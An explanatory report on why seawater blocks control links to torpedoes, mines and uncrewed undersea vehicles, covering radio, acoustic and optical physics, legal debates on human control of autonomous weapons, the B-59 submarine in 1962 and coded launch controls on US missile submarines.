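# Undersea communication limits as a driver of weapon autonomy

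## Control links, autonomy and the stages of an attack

Undersea weapons include torpedoes, mines and armed uncrewed vehicles, and most of them work out of contact with the people who launched them. For more than a century navies have used weapons that they could not instruct after launching or laying them, and the usual explanation is the water. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals, and the other ways of reaching a submerged weapon all limit range, speed or freedom of movement. The water thus takes away the *control link*, which is any channel, whether radio, sound, light or wire, by which a person can receive data from a weapon or send it orders after release. *Release* is the moment when the user launches or lays the weapon.

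This history is relevant to governments' current efforts to agree on rules for weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2026 the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two years to draft an instrument. They put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

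A good link lets an armed drone's crew divert a weapon in flight or wait for a better moment to launch it. The BBC's *How "shift cold" works* gives the US Department of Defense's account of a coalition drone attack on 9 September 2015, on a checkpoint that the Islamic State group held near Shaddadi in Syria. When a motorcycle approached after launch, the crew "shifted cold", meaning that they redirected the weapon in flight, and it came down in an empty field. In a British strike in northwest Syria, described in Forces News' *RAF Reaper drone successfully targets Daesh terrorist with Hellfire missile in Syria*, the crew followed a man for some time and launched only when he was alone.

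A submarine crew that fires a Mark 48, the US Navy's heavyweight torpedo, has something similar as long as the thin wire that unspools behind the torpedo stays intact. Through the wire, the crew can steer the torpedo, give it a different target or shut it down, as the retired US Navy sonarman Aaron Amick explains in TWZ's *Modern Submarine Torpedo Attacks Are Nothing Like What You See*. If the wire breaks, the torpedo follows its last order and its programming. Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* describes this change as a switch to fully autonomous homing. *Homing* means steering by signals received from the target, such as its noise or a sonar echo. If a fishing boat then strayed into the torpedo's path, it would present the same problem as the motorcycle, but the crew could not redirect the torpedo or shut it down.

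### The stages of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into many steps. NATO's quick procedure for fleeting targets has seven: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses such procedures to argue that choosing a target is a chain of tasks, each of which people could in principle delegate to a machine. A weapon can therefore perform some of the tasks while its user performs the others.

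Six stages are enough to describe an attack with an underwater weapon. Detecting means registering that something is there, and classifying means judging what kind of thing it is, perhaps a submarine, a merchant ship or a decoy. Selecting means choosing that object, and not others, to attack. Firing means launching the torpedo or, with a mine, setting off the charge. Guiding means steering the weapon to the target, and aborting means stopping the attack at any point before the explosion. The table shows what the wire changes for a torpedo already in the water.

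| Stage | Wire intact | Wire broken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The crew compares the torpedo's reports with the submarine's own sonar | The torpedo has only its own sonar |
| Classify | The crew can tell the torpedo to ignore a decoy or jammer | Stored software filters out false targets |
| Select | The crew can change the target or redraw the search area | Software ranks the candidates and pursues one |
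| Fire | The crew has already fired | The crew has already fired |
| Guide | The crew can steer by hand or leave the torpedo to home | The torpedo homes by itself |
| Abort | The crew can shut the torpedo down | Nobody can; the torpedo still disables itself if it leaves its search area |

Most of what appears in the right-hand column also happens in the left-hand column. A US Navy brochure, NAVSEA's *MK 48 In-Service Support Equipment*, describes software that passes each sonar detection through several rejection tests. It then tracks and classifies what remains over repeated listening intervals, ranks the possible targets and pursues the most likely one. The wire carries updates on the target's movement to the torpedo and telemetry back to the submarine. The Royal Australian Navy's *Mark 48* states that the weapon runs its programmed search and attack with or without the wire, and that it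 can try again after a miss. So the torpedo can complete the sequence alone from the moment it leaves the tube. The wire lets a person overrule it, usually with better information, because a submarine's sonar gives a finer picture than the small one in a torpedo's nose.

How much a missing control link matters also depends on when in the attack the weapon is released. In March 2026 a US submarine sank an Iranian warship, which Sri Lanka identified as the IRIS Dena, in the Indian Ocean with a single Mark 48 torpedo. It was the first such American sinking since the Second World War. ABC News' *US sub sinks Iranian ship by torpedo in Indian Ocean* (2026) reported that the Pentagon showed what it said was video from the submarine's periscope. Whether or not the torpedo's guidance wire held, people had evidently found, recognised and chosen the ship before launch, and the torpedo then had to find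 it again.

A mine reverses that order. Its users lay it before any target is in sight, and all six stages come after release. They never choose a particular ship, unlike a crew that fires a torpedo without a wire, which chooses its target but cannot correct that choice after firing.

### Autonomy and human control

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition closely follows the US Defense Department's directive on the subject. Official definitions differ, and the differences can determine whether a given torpedo or mine counts as autonomous. One bill before the US Congress, for instance, refers to weapons that need no further intervention by "or communication with" a human operator.

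Autonomy in this sense has little to do with sophistication. The contact mine, which explodes when a hull strikes it, is at the bottom of the scale in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Yet once the mine is in the water, nobody decides where it lies, when it explodes or which ship sets it off. At the other end are weapons with elaborate sensors and software. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Underwater weapons tend to lack that supervision.

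*Human control* is broader than supervision. It means people's ability to decide what is attacked, when and where, through choices made before release or intervention after it. An autonomous weapon can still be under a good deal of human control. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE on LAWS), allows for this by counting a weapon as autonomous even though a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

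Before release, people control a weapon by building or programming in limits on target type, area, depth, time or behaviour. For example, before firing a Mark 48 torpedo, the submarine's weapons officer sets a three-dimensional "kill box" in the water. The torpedo starts to search for targets when it reaches the box, and if it leaves, it makes its warhead safe, stops its engine and sinks. None of this requires a communication link. A 1907 treaty similarly set a time limit, requiring free-floating mines to disable themselves within an hour.

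Such limits work only as long as the forecast behind them holds. Amick reports that submarines on exercise have crossed into their own kill boxes while dodging torpedoes fired back at them. The boxes were sound when drawn, but a torpedo inside one would treat the submarine that launched it as a valid target unless the crew shut it down. The crew can correct the mistake in seconds if the torpedo has a guidance wire, but otherwise they have to remember where the box is and stay out of it.

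*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) argues that the user of any autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, because the weapon is triggered by its surroundings. The paper proposes controls on the weapon's parameters, on the environment in which it operates, and on the interaction between person and machine. Restrictions on target type, area and duration remain effective if the link is lost, and so does a decision to use the weapon only where there are no civilians, at least until civilians arrive. Supervision, intervention and recall orders all require a link, but a timer can still deactivate the weapon without one.

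Losing the ability to call off a weapon is serious because the law of war obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Without a link, the attacker may never learn that anything has changed, and could not stop the attack anyway. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because anything in the area that fits the weapon's target profile is in danger from then on. On that view, laying a mine is already an attack, and its user has to judge in advance everything the mine might meet.

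In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari doubts that people can judge that much in advance. Before activation, a person can decide that a category of object, such as mobile rocket launchers, is a lawful target, describe it to the weapon and set how close a match the weapon must find. But after release, someone or something must still determine that the object on the sensor is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van", and in an autonomous weapon the machine does this. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that people must complete every legal assessment before activation, and that tight limits on target, area and duration make this feasible. Sari replies that a strict reading of this position would outlaw all autonomous weapons, which the ICRC itself does not seek.

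The two sides disagree about what the law requires but largely agree on the facts. Before release, a person can choose the category of target, the area and the period, but not the particular ship. How much this matters depends heavily on how long the weapon operates. A torpedo's run is short, so circumstances have little time to change. But UNIDIR points out that during the long mission of a weapon that lies in wait, political aims may shift or the war may end while the weapon keeps applying its original instructions.

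### Three reasons for silence

A weapon may be out of contact because no link can physically reach it, because an enemy is jamming the link, or because its user avoids communicating to stay hidden. The immediate result is the same in each case, so the effects of jamming or deliberate silence are easily mistaken for effects of the water.

Communication with a weapon is physically impossible when no channel works at the distance, depth and duration that the mission requires. A torpedo can trail a wire back to its submarine for a short run, but a submarine that lays a mine off an enemy harbour and goes home cannot keep a wire attached. A torpedo is also out of contact if its wire breaks partway through its run. When a mission rules out communication, the designer knows this beforehand and can plan the whole weapon around it.

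Jamming interrupts a link that otherwise works. The enemy chooses when to jam, and contact may return, so the designer has to decide what the weapon will do while the link is down. This problem mostly affects drones and other weapons above the surface, and it puts different pressures on human control than the limits of undersea communication do.

Silence by choice is the hardest of the three to recognise from outside. A transmission can reveal a submarine or a lurking weapon, and an opponent can disrupt or take over an open channel. UNIDIR distinguishes between whether communications are possible and whether they are desirable, and finds the second question more paradoxical. Silence makes an undersea weapon useful, but it also prevents the owner from receiving status reports, sending new orders or even knowing where the weapon is.

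If a perfect underwater radio existed, navies would use it where physics had prevented a link, but would leave it switched off much of the time where they had avoided a link for concealment. The two motives often operate together, and a navy has little reason to say which weighed more. The difference still matters for responsibility, because a navy that could have kept a link and chose not to has made a decision about human control, which others can fairly ask it to defend.

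Four families of weapon show how navies dealt with the problem:

- Homing torpedoes follow a vessel's noise or sonar echo, and they need safeguards against attacking the platform that launched them, as the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* notes.
- Influence mines lie in wait and explode in response to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure, without contact.
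- Encapsulated torpedoes, such as the American Mark 60 Captor, sit moored in a container that releases a homing torpedo when its sensors classify a passing vessel as a target.
- Armed uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs) carry weapons with no one aboard, and the extra-large ones (XLUUVs) have room for torpedoes or mines.

The builders and users of all four faced the same practical question: what could people do about control when no link could be had?

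## Why radio fails under water and what other links can carry

Radio waves pass through air almost unhindered, but seawater absorbs them because it conducts electricity. The wave's oscillating electric field drives dissolved ions back and forth, and the ions collide with water molecules, turning the wave's energy into heat. Each metre of water removes the same fraction of the remaining signal, so the signal fades exponentially.

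The usual measure of this fading is the skin depth, the distance over which the strength of the field falls to about 37% (1/e) of its starting value. For a good conductor the formula is

δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

Here δ is the skin depth in metres. The angular frequency ω, in radians per second, is 2π times the frequency in hertz. The magnetic permeability μ is nearly the same in seawater as in a vacuum, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre. The conductivity σ, in siemens per metre, is about 4 for seawater, though it varies with temperature and salinity. The University of Texas' *Electromagnetic Waves in Conductors* uses 5, and treats the sea as a good conductor at radio frequencies below about 1 GHz.

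With σ = 4, the formula reduces to roughly 252 divided by the square root of the frequency. The table gives the results, with losses in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB of loss cuts the power to a tenth, and a signal loses 8.7 dB over each skin depth.

| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss over 20 m of seawater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz (AM broadcasting) | 0.25 m | 690 dB |
| 10 kHz | 2.5 m | 69 dB |
| 1 kHz | 8 m | 22 dB |
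| 76 Hz | 29 m | 6 dB |

At 10 kHz, 20 metres is about eight skin depths. Each skin depth weakens the signal by 8.7 dB, so the total loss is roughly 69 dB, which leaves about one part in eight million of the power. A powerful transmitter and a good receiver can compensate for this severe loss, but no transmitter could make up 690 dB. The University of Illinois' *Imperfect dielectrics, good conductors* calculates that at 1 kHz, 8% of the power is left after 10 metres.

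Lowering the frequency helps only modestly, because the depth a signal reaches is inversely proportional to the square root of its frequency. Reaching ten times as deep requires a hundredth of the frequency. Much of the signal also reflects off the surface. By the University of Texas formula for reflection, a 10 kHz wave coming straight down from the air passes only about 0.1% of its power into the sea, a further loss of 30 dB.

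Recent experiments have sent radio signals much farther than the skin depth would suggest, using waves that travel along the water's surface. In *Electromagnetic signal propagation through lossy media via surface electromagnetic waves* (2024), a 50 MHz radio worked over about 60 metres of pool water, some 600 skin depths. The wave rises to the surface, follows the boundary between water and air, and comes down again at the receiver, so it undergoes full underwater attenuation only on the two short vertical legs. The measurements in *Plasmonics at radio frequencies* (2026) were also made close to the surface, at a depth of 0.3 metres. In seawater the skin depth at 50 MHz is under 4 centimetres, so this method cannot reach a torpedo 10 metres down. Skin depth also limits signalling with magnetic fields. Calculations in *Magnetic Communication with an Acoustically Actuated Magnetoelectric Resonator*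 (2026) show a 20 kHz signal weakening markedly beyond one metre of seawater.

### Very low and extremely low frequencies

Navies that wanted to reach submerged submarines therefore moved to lower radio frequencies. Very low frequency (VLF) stations transmit between 3 and 30 kHz. At about 20 kHz the signal penetrates only tens of feet, according to the U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site* (2001). An antenna radiates efficiently only if its length is a fair fraction of the wavelength, which is 15 kilometres at 20 kHz. The stations are therefore enormous, and the mast at Aguada in Puerto Rico is 367 metres tall.

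Low frequencies also provide little bandwidth, so they carry little data. The U.S. Navy's *Submarine Communications Shore Infrastructure* describes the mid-1990s network of six VLF and seven low-frequency stations, which sent submarines up to four channels of 50 bits per second each. Messages went out in order of priority, in a continuous sequence that normally lasted two hours.

The lowest-frequency American system operated at 76 Hz, in what the Navy called the extremely low frequency (ELF) band. Theoretical work began in 1958, and in 1963 a test station in North Carolina and Virginia reached a deeply submerged submarine 2,500 miles away. The Navy first wanted a system that could survive a direct attack and still send orders to the fleet. Its original design, Project Sanguine, called for more than 100 buried transmitter bunkers and an antenna array covering over 3,000 square miles.

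A trial in December 1972 showed that extremely low-frequency radio could reach a submerged submarine. Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications* reports that USS Tinosa, in the North Atlantic, received a twenty-character message from a transmitter in the United States that radiated less than one watt. The data rate was 0.03 bits per second, so at five bits per character the message would have taken nearly an hour.

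The Navy eventually built a much smaller system than Sanguine, with stations at Clam Lake in Wisconsin and Republic in Michigan that began broadcasting together on 1 October 1989. Clam Lake had more than 28 miles of overhead line. Engineers chose the sites for their poorly conducting bedrock, which sent the current deep into the ground and in effect enlarged the antenna. Together the stations radiated only eight watts, but this was enough to reach submarines hundreds of feet down across most of the world's oceans. The Navy considered the signal virtually jam-proof. Submarines could not reply because none could carry the antenna or supply the power.

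In practice the system served as a "bellringer" that signaled a crew to come shallow and collect a longer message by faster means. In a trial around the end of 1994, a deployed submarine received messages 4 or 13 times longer in the same time, at slightly shorter range. The Navy still switched the system off on 30 September 2004. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Announces Plan to Shut Down ELF Communications System* (2004) cites better communications technology and changing requirements, and HeraldNet's *Navy to scuttle controversial radio antennas* reports that 12 VLF transmitters would replace it. Russia and India have built similar stations.

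At 50 bits per second, such a station would need only a second or two to send a short coded order calling off a weapon. The obstacles are depth and the size of the receiving antenna. According to the Naval Submarine League, a submarine has to move slowly and trail a floating wire to receive VLF or ELF, although the Navy advertised ELF as usable at operational speed. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, judges the long antennas incompatible with small vehicles. Because the broadcast runs one way, the sender also would not know whether the weapon had received the order, or what the weapon was doing when the order arrived.

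### Sound

Sound carries far better under water than radio does. Seawater absorbs about 1 dB per kilometre from a 10 kHz sound wave, by a common approximation, while a radio wave of the same frequency would lose some 3,450 dB over that distance. Sound is therefore the normal means of communication under water beyond a few tens of metres, and it works in both directions.

Sound is also slow. It travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than radio through air. If a submarine sends a question to a torpedo 10 kilometres away, the question takes 6.7 seconds to arrive and the answer takes about as long to return. The exchange therefore takes some 13 seconds, plus any time needed to read the messages and make a decision. A torpedo at 50 knots covers about 340 metres in those 13 seconds.

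An acoustic link can carry less data over longer distances, because absorption rises with frequency. Part of the loss comes from the viscosity of water, and part from dissolved boric acid and magnesium sulphate, which absorb energy as the passing pressure wave shifts their chemical balance. *Listening for ultra-heavy dark matter with underwater acoustic detectors* (2025) describes both mechanisms. At 100 kHz the loss is over 30 dB per kilometre, so only a narrow band of low frequencies can carry a message over a long path. *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) lists the available bandwidth by range, regardless of the coding method.

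Sound also bounces off the surface and the seabed, so the receiver picks up several overlapping copies of each message. At 5,000 symbols per second, an echo that travels 30 metres further than the direct sound arrives 20 milliseconds late and overlaps the symbol sent 100 places later. The receiver has to estimate the pattern of echoes and correct for it, while waves and movement keep changing the pattern.

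Movement also shifts the pitch of a signal, as with a passing siren. This Doppler shift depends on the ratio of the vehicle's speed to the wave's speed, so it is much more severe for underwater sound than for radio, as the *COST INTERACT Whitepaper on Signal Processing for Communications* (2024) notes. The *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) includes recordings from a 2010 experiment off Rhode Island in which a ship moved a transmitter at up to 1.5 metres per second, enough to shift the pitch by 0.1%. A torpedo travelling at 50 knots would shift it by 1.7%. The same speed would shift a radio signal by less than one part in ten million.

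Finally, sound bends towards layers of water where it travels more slowly, because its speed varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. Such a layer can trap sound and carry it a long way, while a receiver above or below may pick up little. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports a trial off La Spezia, Italy, on 19 November 2025, in which underwater vehicles started at random depths, searched for the depth where sound was slowest and chose it as the best for communicating. A survey vehicle can change depth this way, but a mine on the seabed cannot, and a torpedo has to follow its target.

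### Measured rates

JANUS is a NATO standard that gives underwater equipment from different makers a shared signal for making contact. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for underwater acoustic signalling, but notes that it does not define a full network. *Design and Performance Evaluation of SEANet, a Software-defined Networking Platform* (2024) shows settings in which the initial band runs from 9 to 14 kHz and carries 160 coded pulses, or "chips", per second. JANUS uses two chips for every bit to guard against errors, so it carries about 80 bits per second. Its basic message is 64 bits long and takes about a second to send.

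Hardware in recent trials is not much faster. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) send 100 bits per second at 30 watts and need about 5 seconds between transmissions. The node in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026), which its developers tested in lakes and coastal waters, sends 1,000 bits per second and keeps a stable link out to 5.5 kilometres. Its largest packet holds 200 bytes and takes between 5 and 6 seconds to deliver at full range, with 0.3 seconds for the opening signal, 1.6 seconds for the data and 3.7 seconds for travel.

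Much higher data rates have been reported, but under easier conditions. *Transmit Beamforming for High-Rate Underwater Acoustic Communications* (2026) cites a 2021 system that exceeded 600 kilobits per second times kilometres, equivalent to 60 kilobits per second over 10 kilometres. That link ran vertically, from a lander in the deep sea to the surface, and a vertical path suffers far less from echoes than a shallow horizontal one. The paper's beamforming method, which aims the sound along chosen angles, produced no bit errors in the cases tested, but those tests used recorded sea data rather than a moving weapon. In the Rhode Island recordings, the transmitter sent about 5,000 symbols per second over 3 to 7 kilometres, but it was repeating a known test pattern, which carries no new information.

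Relays can extend the range. From the 1990s the US Navy's Seaweb programme linked acoustic modems, seabed sensors and surface gateways so that messages could pass from node to node and on to distant command centres. Strachan (2026), in *Forward…from the Seaweb*, counts some fifty experiments at sea, in waters up to 300 metres deep, and describes networks for areas of 100 to 10,000 square kilometres. The networks exchanged messages with submerged submarines and uncrewed vehicles, even under Arctic ice.

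Work on such networks continues. In February 2026 the US Navy asked industry for a system called NEREUS, which would add routing to existing acoustic modems, though it is unclear what became of the request. *Saab-led consortium completes first phase of Nato underwater network* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in November a group led by the Swedish firm Saab finished the first phase of a common underwater mission network for NATO.

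These networks are evidence that communication under water is possible. But someone has to lay the nodes beforehand, which is much easier off a friendly coast than outside an enemy harbour, and every hop adds delay. Strachan also warns that a communications network is not yet a combat network. Directing weapons through it would require accurate timing and location, positive identification of targets and some arrangement for command authority.

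Like any transmission, an acoustic message can reveal its sender. A mine that only listened for a shutdown code would not reveal itself, but one that reported what it had detected and waited for permission to fire would alert the target ship.

### Blue-green light

Water also absorbs and scatters light, but least in the blue and green part of the spectrum. A blue-green laser or lamp can send millions of bits per second with almost no delay, and a narrow beam is hard to intercept. Range is limited because the water weakens the beam. By commonly used figures, the loss over 100 metres is around 65 dB in clear ocean and 950 dB in a murky harbour.

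*Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* assigns light to fast, secure links between nearby platforms and sound to longer distances. A vehicle could use light to unload its data at a docking station or to receive new orders from another vehicle alongside it. Controlling a torpedo by light would require following it closely and keeping a beam on it.

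Lincoln Laboratory also studied optical communication with submarines while it was working on the 76 Hz system. A beam from above avoids the long horizontal path, but it still has to get through cloud and the water over the receiver. The sender also has to know roughly where to point it.

### Buoys, masts and surfacing

The remaining option is to put an antenna above the water, where radio works normally and a satellite can relay the signal over any distance. In the mid-1990s, American submarines received satellite broadcasts at 4,800 baud, nearly a hundred times the rate of a VLF channel, and the U.S. Navy's *Shipboard Communications Equipment* sets a minimum of 128 kilobits per second for one band of a planned new mast antenna. It also notes that the submarine gives up some of its stealth, because it has to expose a mast that an enemy can detect.

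A submarine can stay deeper by sending only a cable antenna or a buoy toward the surface. Los Angeles-class attack submarines carried a buoyant cable antenna and expendable satellite buoys, while the larger missile submarines had towed buoys. A towed buoy or cable restricts how the submarine moves. An expendable buoy avoids this, but anyone who spots it will still know that a submarine was recently there. Hardly any sound crosses from water into air, so a message sent by acoustic modem needs a gateway with one part in the water and another above it. Wave Gliders, small uncrewed surface craft, were proposed as gateways for a later version of Seaweb.

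Undersea weapons are poorly suited to these methods. A torpedo at full speed cannot raise a mast. A moored mine could have a buoy above it, but the buoy would reveal the mine's position, so ships could avoid it or minesweepers could clear it. Furgolle lists buoys, telescopic masts and antennas towed at shallow depth as workarounds for uncrewed vehicles, but finds none of them well suited to small vehicles. A larger vehicle can surface at set times, but if it does so once a day, an order to stop an attack may take almost a day to reach it.

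### What "near-impossible" means

The table compares how the links might serve a submerged weapon. The detection column covers only the underwater weapon or vehicle, because large shore stations are already widely known.

| Link | Range | Data rate | Delay | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLF radio | Thousands of kilometres from shore, to tens of feet deep | 50 bits per second per channel | Seconds for a short order, plus any wait in the queue | Low; the weapon only receives, but may need an antenna near the surface |
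| 76 Hz radio (US system closed in 2004) | Most of the world's oceans, to hundreds of feet deep | 0.03 bits per second in the 1972 trial | Many minutes, even for a short message | Very low; the weapon only receives |
| Sound | Several kilometres, further with relays | About 80 to 1,000 bits per second in the horizontal systems above | 0.7 seconds per kilometre each way, plus sending time | High if the weapon transmits, low if it only listens |
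| Blue-green light | Tens of metres | Millions of bits per second | Negligible | Low, but another platform must be close by |
| Buoy, mast or surfacing | Worldwide by satellite | Thousands of bits per second or more | About a second once connected, but up to hours or days between contacts | High |

A control link to a submerged weapon is thus "near-impossible" only in a limited sense. Some message can nearly always get through, but the link carries little data, delivers it late, works only at short range or exposes the weapon to detection. A guidance wire avoids most of these problems until it breaks, but it keeps the torpedo attached to its launcher.

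Low data rates limit messages from the weapon more than messages to it. An order to stop fits easily into JANUS's 64 bits, but the evidence that would lead a person to give that order may be too large to send in time. Even a small photograph of 50 kilobytes would take 400 seconds to send at 1,000 bits per second, and a 50-knot torpedo would run about 10 kilometres in that time. The weapon could instead send a few dozen bytes giving the target's bearing, its speed and the class of vessel its software had assigned. An officer could read that in time to act, but would be relying on the software's classification of the target.

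## Crewed submarines and authority given in advance

A submerged submarine has much the same trouble receiving messages as the weapons it carries. Navies first dealt with this by delegating authority to people. They gave captains instructions before sailing and trusted them to apply those instructions to whatever situations arose, as they had done with sailing ships before radio.

NATO calls the general approach mission command. Under its maritime doctrine, *AJP-3.1*, commanders explain the purpose of an operation and let subordinates decide how to achieve it, so that the subordinates can act without constant communication. Anyone unsure of the commander's intent should ask, and a submarine captain has to ask most of these questions in port. The doctrine also describes "command by veto", in which subordinates carry on with a delegated task unless the commander stops them, but this is of little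 use when a submarine may not receive the veto for hours.

### Orders, areas and broadcasts

A captain's written orders set a task and an area to patrol. Rules of engagement state when the crew may use force, within wider legal limits such as the 1936 rules on sinking merchant ships. Once the submarine is at sea, headquarters can change the orders through a scheduled broadcast. To stay hidden, the submarine rarely replies, so headquarters may not know whether the captain has received the change.

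Silence also makes it hard to tell friendly submarines from enemy ones. A warship that detects a submerged contact cannot count on an answer if it asks whose submarine it is. Navies solve this by dividing up the water. Under the US joint maritime doctrine *JP 3-32*, an officer called the submarine operating authority controls the broadcast and allots areas to friendly submarines. Ships and aircraft can attack a submerged contact quickly in areas where no friendly submarine should be, but elsewhere they may have to coordinate with the authority first. The same officer keeps submarines clear of each other, of sonar arrays towed by surface ships and of uncrewed vehicles.

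A Canadian officer, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, compared these authorities to a referee and said that countries take part voluntarily. The arrangement protects only participating countries. In 2009 a British and a French submarine collided underwater, and Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* attributes the accident partly to France's absence from NATO's waterspace management system. It also cites bad luck and the difficulty modern submarines have in detecting each other by sonar because they are so quiet.

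A submarine crew can keep to its assigned areas without contact as long as the assignments stay the same. It needs only a chart, a clock and accurate navigation. Rules about when to shoot are harder to apply without contact, because they usually depend on events the crew has to find out about.

### B-59 in October 1962

The best-known case comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left Kola Bay, in the Arctic, for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about these warheads.

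Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, sailed aboard B-59, one of the four submarines. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described how little the crews knew about the crisis. On 23 October naval headquarters radioed new orders sending each submarine to a patrol area, and warned of possible American provocations. After that, contact with headquarters was unreliable, and the officers followed events through fragments of American public radio. They gathered that the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had come close to war.

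The US Navy planned to drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface, and Washington sent Moscow a notice explaining the procedure. The Soviet captains later said they had not received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University. They heard the explosions but did not know these were a signal.

Accounts of their authority over the nuclear torpedo differ. The Archive reports oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. The written instructions that Arkhipov quoted cover conventional weapons, which a captain could fire on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on B-130, another of the four submarines, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo told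 the captain that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. In the popular version, which appears in a news report from the same year, *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, three officers had to agree to fire, and two wanted to but Arkhipov refused.

American ships and aircraft hunted B-59 until its batteries ran down, and it surfaced on the evening of 27 October. Three men left different accounts of what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept group on board, gave his in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, B-4, gave an interview to the National Security Archive (2022) a decade before it published this account.

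| | Orlov | Arkhipov | Ketov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where he was | On B-59, but not on the conning tower | On the conning tower with Savitsky | On B-4 |
| What alarmed Savitsky | Explosions against the hull while submerged | Searchlights and gunfire from an aircraft after surfacing | American actions after surfacing, which he took for an attack |
| What he ordered | That the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo make it ready | Nothing; the lights had blinded and stunned him | An urgent dive and preparation of the nuclear torpedo |
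| What prevented an attack | He controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced | His sight returned and he saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine | A signals officer blocked the stairs; Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back |

None of the three is an ideal witness. Arkhipov had the best view, but he was defending the Soviet navy's reputation and avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo. Orlov did not see the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not aboard. In 2002 Burr and Blanton reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov later said that Savitsky did give it, but that it never reached the torpedo officer.

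The accounts agree that the captain was out of touch, under great strain and at risk of mistaking harassment for war. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which may be true but depends on the more dramatic versions. The evidence for the general danger is firmer. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes from interviews and Russian sources that poor communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once.

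Orlov quotes Savitsky as shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there." Whatever else happened, it was reasonable to wonder this. Authority that begins when war breaks out is hard to use safely if the person holding it cannot tell whether the war has started. Another Soviet submarine, B-88, sailed towards Pearl Harbor that month with orders to attack the base if the crisis turned into war. It could still receive new instructions. On 14 November headquarters ordered it home, then cancelled the order the same day.

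### Missile submarines and the code from outside

The problem is most serious for nuclear missile submarines. The government wants to be equally certain that they will fire if it gives the order and that they will not fire otherwise.

Until the 1990s the US Navy relied on its crews to prevent an unauthorised launch. John Weinstein, a nuclear policy official, described the procedures in a late-1980s article for the Naval Submarine League. Only the president, or a successor, could authorise a launch. On board, a two-person team checked that the order was genuine. The captain and the executive officer, the second-in-command, each checked it independently and then had to authorise the launch separately. Different people controlled the keys to the fire-control system, the launcher and the firing trigger. The captain could stop the process at any point.

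These rules made it difficult for any one person to launch and easy for the captain, at least, to stop a launch. But the crew could physically fire without anyone ashore, so enough officers could have done so if they had conspired or convinced themselves that a false order was genuine.

A lock that opens only with a code from outside would prevent this. The Pentagon's manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) classes such coded devices among the measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Other American nuclear forces already had them. On submarines the drawback was the unreliable communication link. If an enemy destroyed the transmitters before the code went out, a submarine whose main purpose was to survive such an attack and respond would be unable to fire its missiles. The Navy argued publicly that its crews and procedures were safe enough without a lock.

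Since 1997, the crews of US missile submarines have needed a message from outside to launch their nuclear weapons. In 1992 a federal committee chaired by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick examined whether to fit coded control devices to nuclear weapons at sea. Most of its findings remain secret, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon carried out the committee's recommendation for missile submarines. In September 1994 the Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) announced a plan to equip all US nuclear weapon systems, including submarines, with these devices by 1997. According to NTI, the work on missile submarines finished in 1996 or 1997. The new system was fully in place by 1 October 1997.

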